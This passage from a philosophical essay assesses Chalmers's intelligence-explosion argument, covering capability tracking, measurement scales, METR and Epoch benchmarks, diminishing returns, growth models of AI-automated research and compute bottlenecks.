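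Training experiments show more concretely how one skill can rise at another's expense. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small language model for correct answers in one subject, then in another. Training on science alone brought the model to 38.3% on a science test, and further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4%. When the model trained on mathematics first and then science, it scored 40.8% on science. The effect of mathematical training on science therefore depended on what the model had already learned. The training method also matters. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement transfer their gains to other tasks much better than models trained to imitate worked examples, which often forget other skills. These results concern small gains in particular models, but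 they make it hard to treat *H* as a function of *G* alone.

### Tracking within one type of system

Chalmers makes two observations that reduce what the second premise has to claim. The simpler one is that loose tracking, like strict tracking, only has to hold within one type of system, φ. A system of another type that is brilliant at design but knows no chemistry is therefore irrelevant. It also doesn't matter if skills that go together in people can occur separately in machines, as long as they go together in one kind of machine.

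However, both premises must hold for the same type of system. A narrower type makes it easier for *G* to track *H*, but may make it harder for *G* to strictly track *G′*. Suppose that φ consists of deep-learning systems trained on a broad range of science, and that the best designers of networks would be specialists with no such training. Restricting successors to φ then excludes the best ones available. If this reduces the gain per generation from 20% to 10%, a hundredfold rise in *G* takes 49 generations instead of 26.

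A useful φ must be defined by something a developer can recognise, such as an architecture or a training method, without already knowing whether *G* and *H* rise together. If φ is defined as the class of systems in which they do, tracking within φ is true by definition. We would still need to show that anyone can build a series of such systems with *G* rising each time, which is what the premise was supposed to establish.

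### The route through *H′*

*H* can also grow along with *G* when *G* doesn't track *H* itself, as long as *G* tracks *H′*, the capacity to create systems with *H*. Chalmers's example is happiness. It isn't especially plausible that better designers are happier, since designing neural networks doesn't seem to require happiness. But it is somewhat more plausible that they would be better at creating happy systems. If so, happiness could explode along with design skill even if the designers themselves became no happier.

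For most capabilities, it is much easier to believe that design skill brings the ability to create systems with the capability than that it brings the capability itself. Someone who is good at designing networks in general ought to be good at designing them for many particular purposes, even without sharing the networks' abilities. A designer who knows little chemistry might build a network that is excellent at it. Chalmers suspects that even where design skill correlates only weakly with a capability, it will correlate more strongly with the capacity to create systems that have it. He thinks there will probably be enough such capabilities to make any explosion interesting, though he calls the extent of the correlation a substantive open question.

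Scientific ability may grow without this route. Designing networks involves forming hypotheses, running experiments and interpreting the results, so a system that gets better at it may also become a better scientist, though how far the improvement carries over is an empirical question. This may be why Chalmers rated science above happiness as a candidate for an explosion.

Wisdom is a harder case than either. If it correlates poorly even with intelligence, as Chalmers expected, there is little reason to think it will rise directly with design skill. The route through *H′* helps only if designers can tell when they have succeeded. They can easily check a network's predictions of how a protein folds, but it is much harder to check whether its advice is wise or only sounds wise. If it takes wisdom to judge wisdom, *H′* may stay low until the designers become wiser. Happiness is also hard to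 check, since a system that reports being happy may not be.

Where *G* does track *H′*, the proof is almost the same until the end. Some system in the chain passes the threshold and can create a system with *H* above the target, but that second system will exist only if someone creates it. With direct tracking, *H* rises with *G* whether or not anybody wants it to. With tracking through *H′*, as Chalmers says, happiness explodes only if the designers choose to use their capacity to create happy systems. His conclusion still holds "absent defeaters", because he counts a lack of motivation to create systems with *H* as a defeater. But designers could keep improving *G* indefinitely without *H* ever rising.

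*The Biointelligence Explosion* imagines parents using genetic engineering to choose their children's traits, with both intelligence and well-being increasing over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. Well-being increases because hardly any parent would choose a depressive child, not because more intelligent people are automatically happier. If parents stopped caring about their children's moods, intelligence could keep rising without well-being.

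Choosing a successor for its *H* may also reduce the gain in *G*. *G′* and *H′* are the highest values of each capability that a system could give a successor, and the same successor need not achieve both. For example, a designer with a *G* of 100 might be able to build either a system with a *G* of 200 and an *H* of 5, or one with a *G* of 110 and an *H* of 400. Its *G′* is 200 and its *H′* is 400, but choosing the successor with the higher *H* cuts the gain in *G* from 100% to 10%. Chalmers avoids this conflict by allowing *H* to grow "in a line of offshoots" as well as in the main line of descent. The designer can then build both systems and let only the one with the higher *G* continue the chain. It still has to devote computing power and effort to the offshoot in every generation in which anyone wants more *H*.

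The need for someone to choose to build such systems may not be much of an obstacle for welcome capabilities, such as finding cures, since plenty of people would want to build them. For unwelcome capabilities, such as making weapons, that need is mildly reassuring, but only as long as everyone who could build the systems decides not to.

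## On what scale can a capability grow in proportion?

Every calculation so far is based on the assumption that one system can be 10% better than another at designing deep-learning systems. But Chalmers requires only that a parameter put systems in the right order. Strict tracking is a claim about ratios, and the ratios between a parameter's numbers give no information about the systems if the numbers show only their order.

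### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the standard classification of scales in 1946. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers means anything. The Mohs scale of hardness rates talc 1, gypsum 2 and diamond 10 because each mineral scratches the ones below it. The numbers 1, 5 and 70 would record the same order.

On an interval scale, the gaps between numbers also mean something, but the zero is a convention. Warming from 10°C to 20°C is as large a change as warming from 20°C to 30°C, and this remains true in Fahrenheit. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. On a ratio scale, such as weight or length, zero means none of the quantity, so ratios mean something too. A bag that weighs twice as much as another in kilograms also weighs twice as much in pounds.

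Bales and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to the proportionality thesis. If design capacity *C* increases in proportion to intelligence *I*, then *C* = *a* × *I* for some positive constant *a*. This makes sense only if amounts of intelligence can be multiplied, as real numbers can. If systems can only be ranked, we can say that one is more intelligent than another but not that it is *a* times as intelligent, so there is no proportionality thesis to assess. The same objection applies to any other driving capability.

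Strict tracking needs more than a ranking but less than a ratio scale, because it requires only a fact about which of two improvements is larger. It compares one ratio with another, and raising every value of *G* to the same positive power doesn't change the result. For example, we could measure square fields by their sides or by their areas and still agree about which of two enlargements was proportionally greater.

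We can use an interval scale if we restate the thesis in terms of gaps. Whenever one system exceeds another by some number of points, the best system it can create must exceed the best the other can create by at least as many points. Chalmers started with something close to this in 2010, when he defined δ as a difference in intelligence. He only later suggested treating it as a ratio, so that a fixed multiple of human intelligence could count as superintelligence.

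### The same machines on different scales

Suppose that each system can create a successor whose *G* is exactly 1 higher than its own. A system with a *G* of 3 has 3/2 times the *G* of a system with a *G* of 2, but its best successor has only 4/3 times the *G* of the other's best successor, so strict tracking fails. If we instead measure the same systems by 2 to the power *G*, the two systems score 8 and 4, and their best successors score 16 and 8. Both ratios are 2, so strict tracking holds.

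| Measure | Five successive systems | Growth factor at each step | Does strict tracking hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| log₂(*G* + 1) | 1, 1.58, 2, 2.32, 2.58 | 1.58, 1.26, 1.16, 1.11 | no |
| *G* | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 | no |
| 2 to the power *G* | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | yes |
| 2 to the power 2 to the power *G* | 4, 16, 256, 65,536, 4.3 billion | 4, 16, 256, 65,536 | yes |

Every row describes the same five machines. Depending on the row, their progress is slowing down, steady or accelerating wildly.

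Chalmers concedes part of this. If the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, he writes, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to measures close enough to intuitive ones that "far greater than human" keeps its ordinary meaning. The AI researcher Toby Walsh imposes a similar restriction in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), where he supposes that intelligence can be measured and defines the singularity as exponential growth of the measure on "an appropriate and reasonable scale". Neither restriction provides a way to choose between two measures that seem reasonable.

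Rescaling can also make an argument succeed when it ought to fail. In the standard example of strict tracking's failure, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the series never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. If we instead measure each system by 1 divided by its distance below that limit, the first four systems score 4.7, 8.8, 17.0 and 33.5. The growth factors are 1.88, 1.94 and 1.97, so strict tracking holds on this scale.

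This trick can't always turn a levelling-off into an unlimited explosion. Chalmers's parameters must assign a number to every system, and a system 30% better than the starting point would have a negative score on the new measure. More generally, if some possible system is better than everything in the chain, no system in the chain can exceed its score on any measure, so *G* cannot amplify itself forever. But Chalmers requires self-amplification over only a limited number of generations. For any finite chain in which each system creates the best successor it can, we can score the systems 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and strict tracking will hold along the chain.

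The relation between two capabilities also depends on the scales used to measure them. In the earlier example with a ceiling, *H* = 10*G*/(*G* + 9), so *H* stays below 10 however large *G* becomes. But if we measure the second capability by *H*/(10 − *H*) instead, it equals *G*/9, which grows in proportion to *G* without limit. People make the same change when they express accuracy as odds. When a system improves from 90% to 99.9% accuracy, its accuracy rises by 11%, but its odds of being right rise 111-fold, from 9:1 to 999:1.

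Which description is better depends on what the system is for. Someone who asks it a single question will notice only a modest improvement. But if a project needs a thousand correct answers in a row, the chance of success rises from practically nothing to about 37%, assuming the errors are independent. Chess players use a scale based on odds, in which each 400-point difference in Elo rating multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning, even though they look like diminishing returns to exponentially growing computing power.

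Chalmers's definitions seem to permit such a switch. *G* loosely tracks a capability if it loosely tracks some parameter that measures that capability, and *H*/(10 − *H*) orders systems exactly as *H* does. Read literally, the definition allows *H* to explode while remaining below a fixed ceiling. Chalmers mentions in parentheses that one could require degrees of the parameter to correspond to degrees of the capability "in some formal or intuitive sense". The argument needs this requirement, because otherwise a convenient choice of measure could be most of what makes both premises true.

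Some facts are the same on every scale. One is the takeoff condition, which requires only that a system can create a better one. Another is whether and when the chain passes a landmark fixed independently of the measure, such as being able to do a named task. Suppose the task requires an *H* of 9.5, and *G* starts at 1 and doubles every generation. *H* first exceeds 9.5 in generation 8. On the odds scale the requirement becomes 19, and the chain still passes it in generation 8. By contrast, *H* never rises a hundredfold on the original scale, but it does by generation 7 on the odds scale.

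The argument's conclusion is therefore safer as a claim about landmarks, such as doing a particular task that no person can do, than as a claim about multiples of human ability, because such a landmark requires only a ranking. Chalmers defines superintelligence as being as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. This definition compares the sizes of two gaps, so it also requires more than a ranking.

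### Hutter on what could explode

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) complains that Chalmers avoids defining intelligence and so leaves it unclear what an explosion would be. Hutter argues that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. If a simulated world and everyone in it sped up at the same rate, the inhabitants would notice no change unless they could see outside. Outside observers would see a process too fast to follow, and might eventually be unable to tell it from noise. In his reply, Chalmers is more optimistic that an explosion would be noticeable, because some processes would probably not speed up and better algorithms would bring qualitative changes. He thinks we could distinguish gains in speed from gains in algorithms reasonably well, and then stipulate which count as gains in intelligence.

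Hutter also offers a measure of intelligence, which he defines as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is its expected performance averaged over all environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, and lies between 0 and 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it, so real systems can only approach it. A measure with a maximum appears to rule out an intelligence explosion.

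In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, a player that never made a mistake would have the maximum possible intelligence, and faster hardware would not raise it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, although finding it would take far too much computation. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence *I* at time *t* is *t*, so that it approaches the maximum of 1 as *t* approaches 1. If we measure its intelligence by 1/(1 − *I*) instead, the score goes to infinity in finite time. He calls this a mathematical singularity but probably not a real explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a program that gains 0.001 on it becomes only a tiny bit more intelligent, whatever its starting score.

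But Hutter doesn't think a bounded scale settles the matter. Among agents near the top, a tiny lead might decide which survives or gains power, much as a fraction of a second decides a race. It also matters how far below the maximum people are. He doubts we are close to it, though he can't rule it out. If we are far below, a bounded rise could still take machines past anything we would recognise as a limit.

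### Measures made by humans

In *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), Dennett complains about human-centred measures. Chalmers replied, in part, that the argument might also succeed on a less human-centred measure that humans did not devise, and that Dennett had given no reason to reject any of its premises.

His other reply, that a human-centred measure would still capture something people care about, works well for landmarks but less well for proportionality. If machines become able to cure a disease, it hardly matters that people chose diseases as the test. But a human-centred measure could rank every machine correctly and still stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, perhaps because it makes finer distinctions where people differ from one another. The ratios would then be wrong, and strict tracking could hold or fail because of the stretching.

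### Minutes and points

The best-known measure of current AI systems is human-centred by design. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to those times, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Because minutes have a true zero, horizons are on a ratio scale.

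The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. The index's method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. The zero is therefore a convention, and the index is at best an interval scale.

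OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR estimates their time horizons at 214 minutes and about 12 hours, a 3.4-fold rise. Epoch's index rose 5.6 points between the two models, from 150 to 155.6. The percentage increase is not meaningful because the index's zero point is arbitrary. It is 3.7% on Epoch's scores, but would be 56% if Epoch had subtracted 140 from every score.

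The 3.4-fold rise is informative but very uncertain. METR revised its method between the two readings, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If GPT-5's value fell by the full 20%, the rise would be 4.2-fold. A larger problem is that METR has too few hard tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 still solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not put a tight upper bound on its ability. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a rise of between 1.4-fold and 18.5-fold from 214 minutes.

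METR published a further update in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with a new set that includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This is a second-hand, rounded figure. Epoch gave Astra 167 points in September. If we take a working week as 40 hours, the two measures compare as follows:

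| Step | Change in time horizon | Change in index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.4-fold | 5.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra | about 3.3-fold | 11.4 points |

Both measures rank the three models in the same order. But the two steps are about equal in horizon, whereas in points the later step is twice as large as the earlier one. This difference matters because testing for strict tracking requires knowing whether a later gain is at least as large as an earlier one. These figures are far too rough to show that the measures really conflict. The steps are also not generations in Chalmers's sense, because rival companies with growing budgets built the models. Still, more precise figures might not remove the disagreement, because a fixed number of points need not always correspond to the same multiple of the horizon.

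A ratio scale for human time also doesn't automatically provide a ratio scale for machine skill. Suppose a model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. If it gets through an hour safely 90% of the time, its horizon is 6.6 hours. At 99% the horizon is 69 hours, and at 99.9% it is 693 hours. Reliability can never exceed 100%, but the horizon grows without limit, like Hutter's rescaled chess score. Someone who cares about long projects has good reason to prefer the horizon to reliability, but measuring it in units of time doesn't settle which scale to use.

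The choice of tasks also affects the ratios. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, partly because software has to be able to score them, and that its human times come from a small and biased sample. If those people took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ratios would not change. If they were unusually slow only on the long tasks, the later rises would look too large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons for real work. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, the growth factor depends on whose tasks we use.

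Neither measure is about designing and training deep-learning systems. METR has proposed one that comes closer, the "expenditure horizon". *METR introduces a new metric*, in The Decoder, describes it as the budget at which an AI system and human researchers achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The estimates for six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300. Dollars also form a ratio scale, but a model with a horizon of $0 has no ratio to any other model, and Chalmers's definitions exclude it because they require positive parameters. The measure can therefore support a claim about proportional growth only among models that have made some real progress.

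The argument can use the index only in the version that compares gaps, and the index's points should not be converted into percentages. It can use the time horizon in the version that compares ratios, provided someone explains why doubling the horizon from an hour is as large an improvement as doubling it from a week. Defining two improvements as equal when they take equal effort would not help, because that would rule out diminishing returns by definition.

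Claims about landmarks avoid this difficulty. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, from METR's November update, that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and its staff judged none of the results useful. Designing an evaluation that the staff would use could serve as a useful landmark, because whether a later model can do it does not depend on whether capability is measured in minutes, points or dollars.

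## Do returns diminish too fast for self-amplification to last?

Even if everyone agreed on a scale for skill at designing and training deep-learning systems, strict tracking could fail because each improvement takes more work than the one before. Chalmers counted this among three structural obstacles to an explosion, which are ways the range of possible systems might rule one out whatever people or machines wanted to do.

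### Three structural obstacles

People may already be near the highest *G* that any system can have. Or higher levels may exist, but people may be unable to build a system that reaches them, so there would be no takeoff point. Or people may be able to build a better system, but the gains may then shrink with each generation.

Chalmers accepted that physics and the theory of computation set some limit on intelligence, but saw little reason to think human minds are close to it, since it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just below the maximum. On takeoff, he relied on his arguments for the earlier premises, which suggest that people can copy what a brain does and then improve on the copy. He thought designers were unlikely to get stuck at a local peak, where every small change makes the system worse, because designs can vary in an enormous number of ways and designers can leap to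 a distant design they expect to be better.

He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious of the three. He replied that, if anything, a 10% gain in the relevant capacities would lead to breakthroughs and so to a gain of more than 10% in the next generation. The difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, he wrote, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. He added that even a limited gain in intelligence would have some of the effects of an explosion if it came with a large gain in speed.

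McDermott's converging series expresses this last obstacle mathematically, and Chalmers's reply to him gives no reason to expect steps that don't shrink. But suppose that the gain a system can make depends only on its own *G* and varies smoothly with it. If the chain levels off at 1.21 times our *G*, the possible gain must fall to zero there, so a system at exactly that level could not improve on itself. A critic who expects convergence must therefore accept that the takeoff condition fails at some level. If there is no such level, the chain eventually passes any target, though perhaps extremely slowly.

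### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years, which is why many advocates of the hypothesis assume much faster growth. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

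Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that growth this fast, sustained until machines are as far beyond people in intelligence as people are beyond mice, is implausible enough to need very strong evidence. Fast growth often levels off. A well-known model from 1960 fitted a hyperbola to the growth of world population and implied an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

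Good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty US-approved drugs, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Machines may avoid one cause of this decline, because they can absorb existing knowledge more easily than people. But Thorstad argues that the main cause is the difficulty of the remaining problems, which machines would face too.

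His third reason is that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. The fourth is that physical constraints make further progress harder. Packing more transistors into a chip makes it harder to power without overheating, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

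Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the quantities that have recently grown fast. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he thinks few people will believe. This seems the weakest of the five objections to the restated argument. It depends on the choice of scale, as with Elo ratings in chess, and it concerns how hardware affects performance rather than how design skill improves the next designer.

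Thorstad objects that the Turing example shows the returns at only one moment. Sceptics can agree that proportionality held then and still deny that it will hold through a long series of improvements. Chalmers also chose a very favourable moment, the birth of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. This objection is right, because I. J. Good's successors need evidence about the whole period over which they expect *G* to rise, and one anecdote about Turing doesn't provide it. Thorstad also thinks the example conflates intelligence with skill at design.

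However, the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find counts less against lasting self-amplification than it seems to. One of Thorstad's main examples is Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years. He cites an economic study that found an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of chip research between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace by increasing its research effort about eighteen-fold. That is a little over four doublings, during which transistor counts doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of research effort brought about five doublings of the result. If chips had been doing the research, and twice the transistors had meant twice the research, progress would have accelerated despite the fall in productivity. These are strong assumptions, and the research effort here includes capital as well as people. But the example shows that diminishing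 returns alone are not enough to stop self-amplification, which also depends on how much the supply of research grows.

### When AI supplies the research

Bostrom defines the rate at which intelligence improves as the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to further improvement. Thorstad objects that Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, such as the simplifications engineers could make to an emulated brain, support only a burst of early progress. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones introduced a model of technological progress in general that makes both parts of the ratio precise.

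Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of computing power can do, and let *E* be the research input. In the model, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ × *A*^(−β). The exponent λ measures the effect of extra research, and is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

1. If people do the research and *E* grows steadily, *A* settles into steady growth when the two factors cancel, which happens when β times the growth rate of *A* equals λ times the growth rate of *E*. So each doubling of research input brings λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is the returns to research, *r*.
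2. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling *A* allows twice as many AI researchers to run. *E* is then proportional to *A*.
3. Putting *A* in place of *E*, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β).
4. Each time *A* doubles, its growth rate is therefore multiplied by 2^(λ−β), and the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long.

Growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is greater than 1. The table shows what happens when β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

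| λ (and so *r*) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years to 7 doublings (128-fold) | Years to 10 doublings (1,024-fold) | Years to 20 doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.52 | 34 | 122 | about 7,900 |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 14 | 30 | 273 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

With *r* below 1, growth slows but never stops, so *r* affects how soon *A* reaches a given threshold but not whether it does. If a hundredfold rise is enough, as in Chalmers's examples, an *r* of 0.7 roughly doubles the wait compared with an *r* of 1. Even with an *r* of 0.4, the rise takes a few decades, which is within what Chalmers meant by "soon after". For a millionfold rise, lowering *r* from 1 to 0.4 lengthens the wait from 20 years to several thousand.

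The model also makes strict tracking measurable. Let *G′* be the most efficient system that a system *G* can produce in one year with a fixed stock of computers. As efficiency rises, the ratio of their efficiencies, *G′/G*, stays the same if *r* is 1, rises if *r* is above 1 and falls towards 1 if *r* is below 1. Strict tracking therefore holds for efficiency exactly when *r* is at least 1. If *r* is 0.7, strict tracking fails at every step, but efficiency can still rise a hundredfold.

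There are two reasons for caution about applying this to skill at design. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that more copies of the same researcher amount to an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. He thinks the model may understate what is possible for this reason, since AI could also work on making each researcher better. He also warns that the absence of any ceiling is a byproduct of the simple formula. A more flexible equation can easily make growth level off. (Ord uses the letter *r* for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β.)

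### Estimates of the returns to research

The best-known recent estimates for AI come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that Ho and Whitfill's central values of *r* for three subfields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. All three central values are above the threshold, but two of the intervals extend well below it. Ho and Whitfill think the data behind the debate are shakier than most people realise.

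According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an earlier survey of software by Erdil and colleagues (2024) was similarly inconclusive, but showed that returns may be high enough for growth to accelerate. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that few areas of software have frequent measurements over time, and that computer chess is one of them. It also warns that the simple model overstates the case for acceleration if progress in one kind of software comes partly from progress elsewhere.

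Chan and colleagues calculate what the newer estimates would imply if AI did all the research and nothing else limited progress. The averages across the three subfields are a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

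The λ in this calculation is surprisingly high. It implies that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, whereas the standard version of the model assumes that λ is at most 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, cites a value of only about 0.4 from Erdil and colleagues for the chess program Stockfish, the case with by far the best data. We can't lower λ alone, because the estimates of λ and β depend on each other. But we can hold *r* at the average of about 1.39 and see how much the split between λ and β matters.

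| λ | β | Months until progress is ten times as fast | Rise in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 | about 370-fold |
| 1 | 0.72 | 23 | about 3,900-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 54 | about 940 million-fold |

So *r* determines whether growth speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. In the bottom row, the speed-up depends on *r* staying above 1 while efficiency rises almost a billionfold. Thorstad's objection about local evidence applies fully there, because no estimate from the past decade covers anything close to that range. The objection is weaker for the top row, where efficiency rises 370-fold, but that is still a long extrapolation.

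Chan and colleagues list several reasons why estimates of *r* could be wrong. Developers were rapidly adding computing power during the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to software probably depended on bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps far more at large scale than at small scale. On a fixed stock of computers, *r* would then be lower than the estimates suggest. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. Ho and Whitfill measure research input by counting people who publish papers, which could bias the result in either direction. Economists have tested such models only on growth of a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether they hold at much higher rates.

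Another assumption is that doubling efficiency doubles research input. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's *Rebooting the singularity* uses a model in which research input is proportional to *A*^γ, so it can grow more slowly than efficiency, though the default is γ = 1. Step 4 above then gives λγ − β in place of λ − β, so growth speeds up only if γ*r* is greater than 1. With an *r* of 1.39, γ must be above 0.72.

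In an online discussion of the draft, a critic argued that a second copy of an AI system is worth less than a second human researcher, who brings different training and ideas. A co-author replied with the example of Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Copies of Ava could retrain and develop their own ideas, and all would be as able as she is, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The critic accepted this for a few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. I doubt that argument can settle this, but γ doesn't have to fall far below 1 to matter. At the lowest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, an *r* of 1.2, γ would have to stay above 0.83 for self-amplification to last.

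### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers test ideas by training and running models, so research needs computing power as well as thought. If a laboratory gained a million researchers but no more computers, most of them might be left waiting for their experiments to run. Whether this would prevent an explosion depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking more, for example by choosing more carefully which ones to run.

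Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, either input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits what the other can achieve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case requires when AI does the research and the stock of computers is fixed:

- With σ above 1, growth explodes if λ is greater than β, as in the simple model.
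- With σ equal to 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's weight in research. An *r* of 1.39 is then enough only if that weight is above 72%.
- With σ below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

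They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computers from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose. We would expect this if computers can replace researchers, and it gives a σ of 2.58. But the companies' largest models also grew much larger. If research needs experiments close to the size of those models, the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. The companies shifted their spending towards experiments anyway, which suggests that researchers can't do without them. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

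The data therefore support opposite conclusions depending on what counts as an experiment. There are also only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They took this ratio from a report about OpenAI in 2024, and they say that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time.

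More efficient software can also let a laboratory run more experiments with the same computing power. If the number of experiments doubles whenever efficiency doubles, both inputs grow together and neither holds the other back. This works for experiments of a fixed size, but not if researchers have to test ideas near the scale of the largest models and developers use every gain in efficiency to make those models more ambitious. The outcome therefore depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and test. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that further research might improve the extrapolation. They regard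 the question as open.

Even a real bottleneck allows a burst of progress. In the formula that economists normally use, with equal weight on labour and computing, unlimited labour raises total research effort by a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)) if the computers stay the same. That is a factor of 2 if σ is 0.5, 32 if it is 0.83, and about 1,000 if it is 0.91. The middle case matches an example in Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where unlimited superhuman AI makes software progress about 30 times as fast. The pace would fall again as ideas became harder to find. Knowing that σ is below 1 is therefore enough to rule out a runaway process, but estimating the size of the burst requires knowing σ quite precisely.

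### Explosions, speed-ups and fizzles

Estimates from a decade of AI research cover too short a period to show what would happen over many generations. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for longer-run evidence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra cognitive work a system can do after it uses its cognitive work to improve hardware or algorithms for thinking. He argued that human evolution counts against sharply diminishing returns, because getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection made these gains without becoming a better designer as brains improved, so he reasoned that a designer that improves along with its products should do better still.

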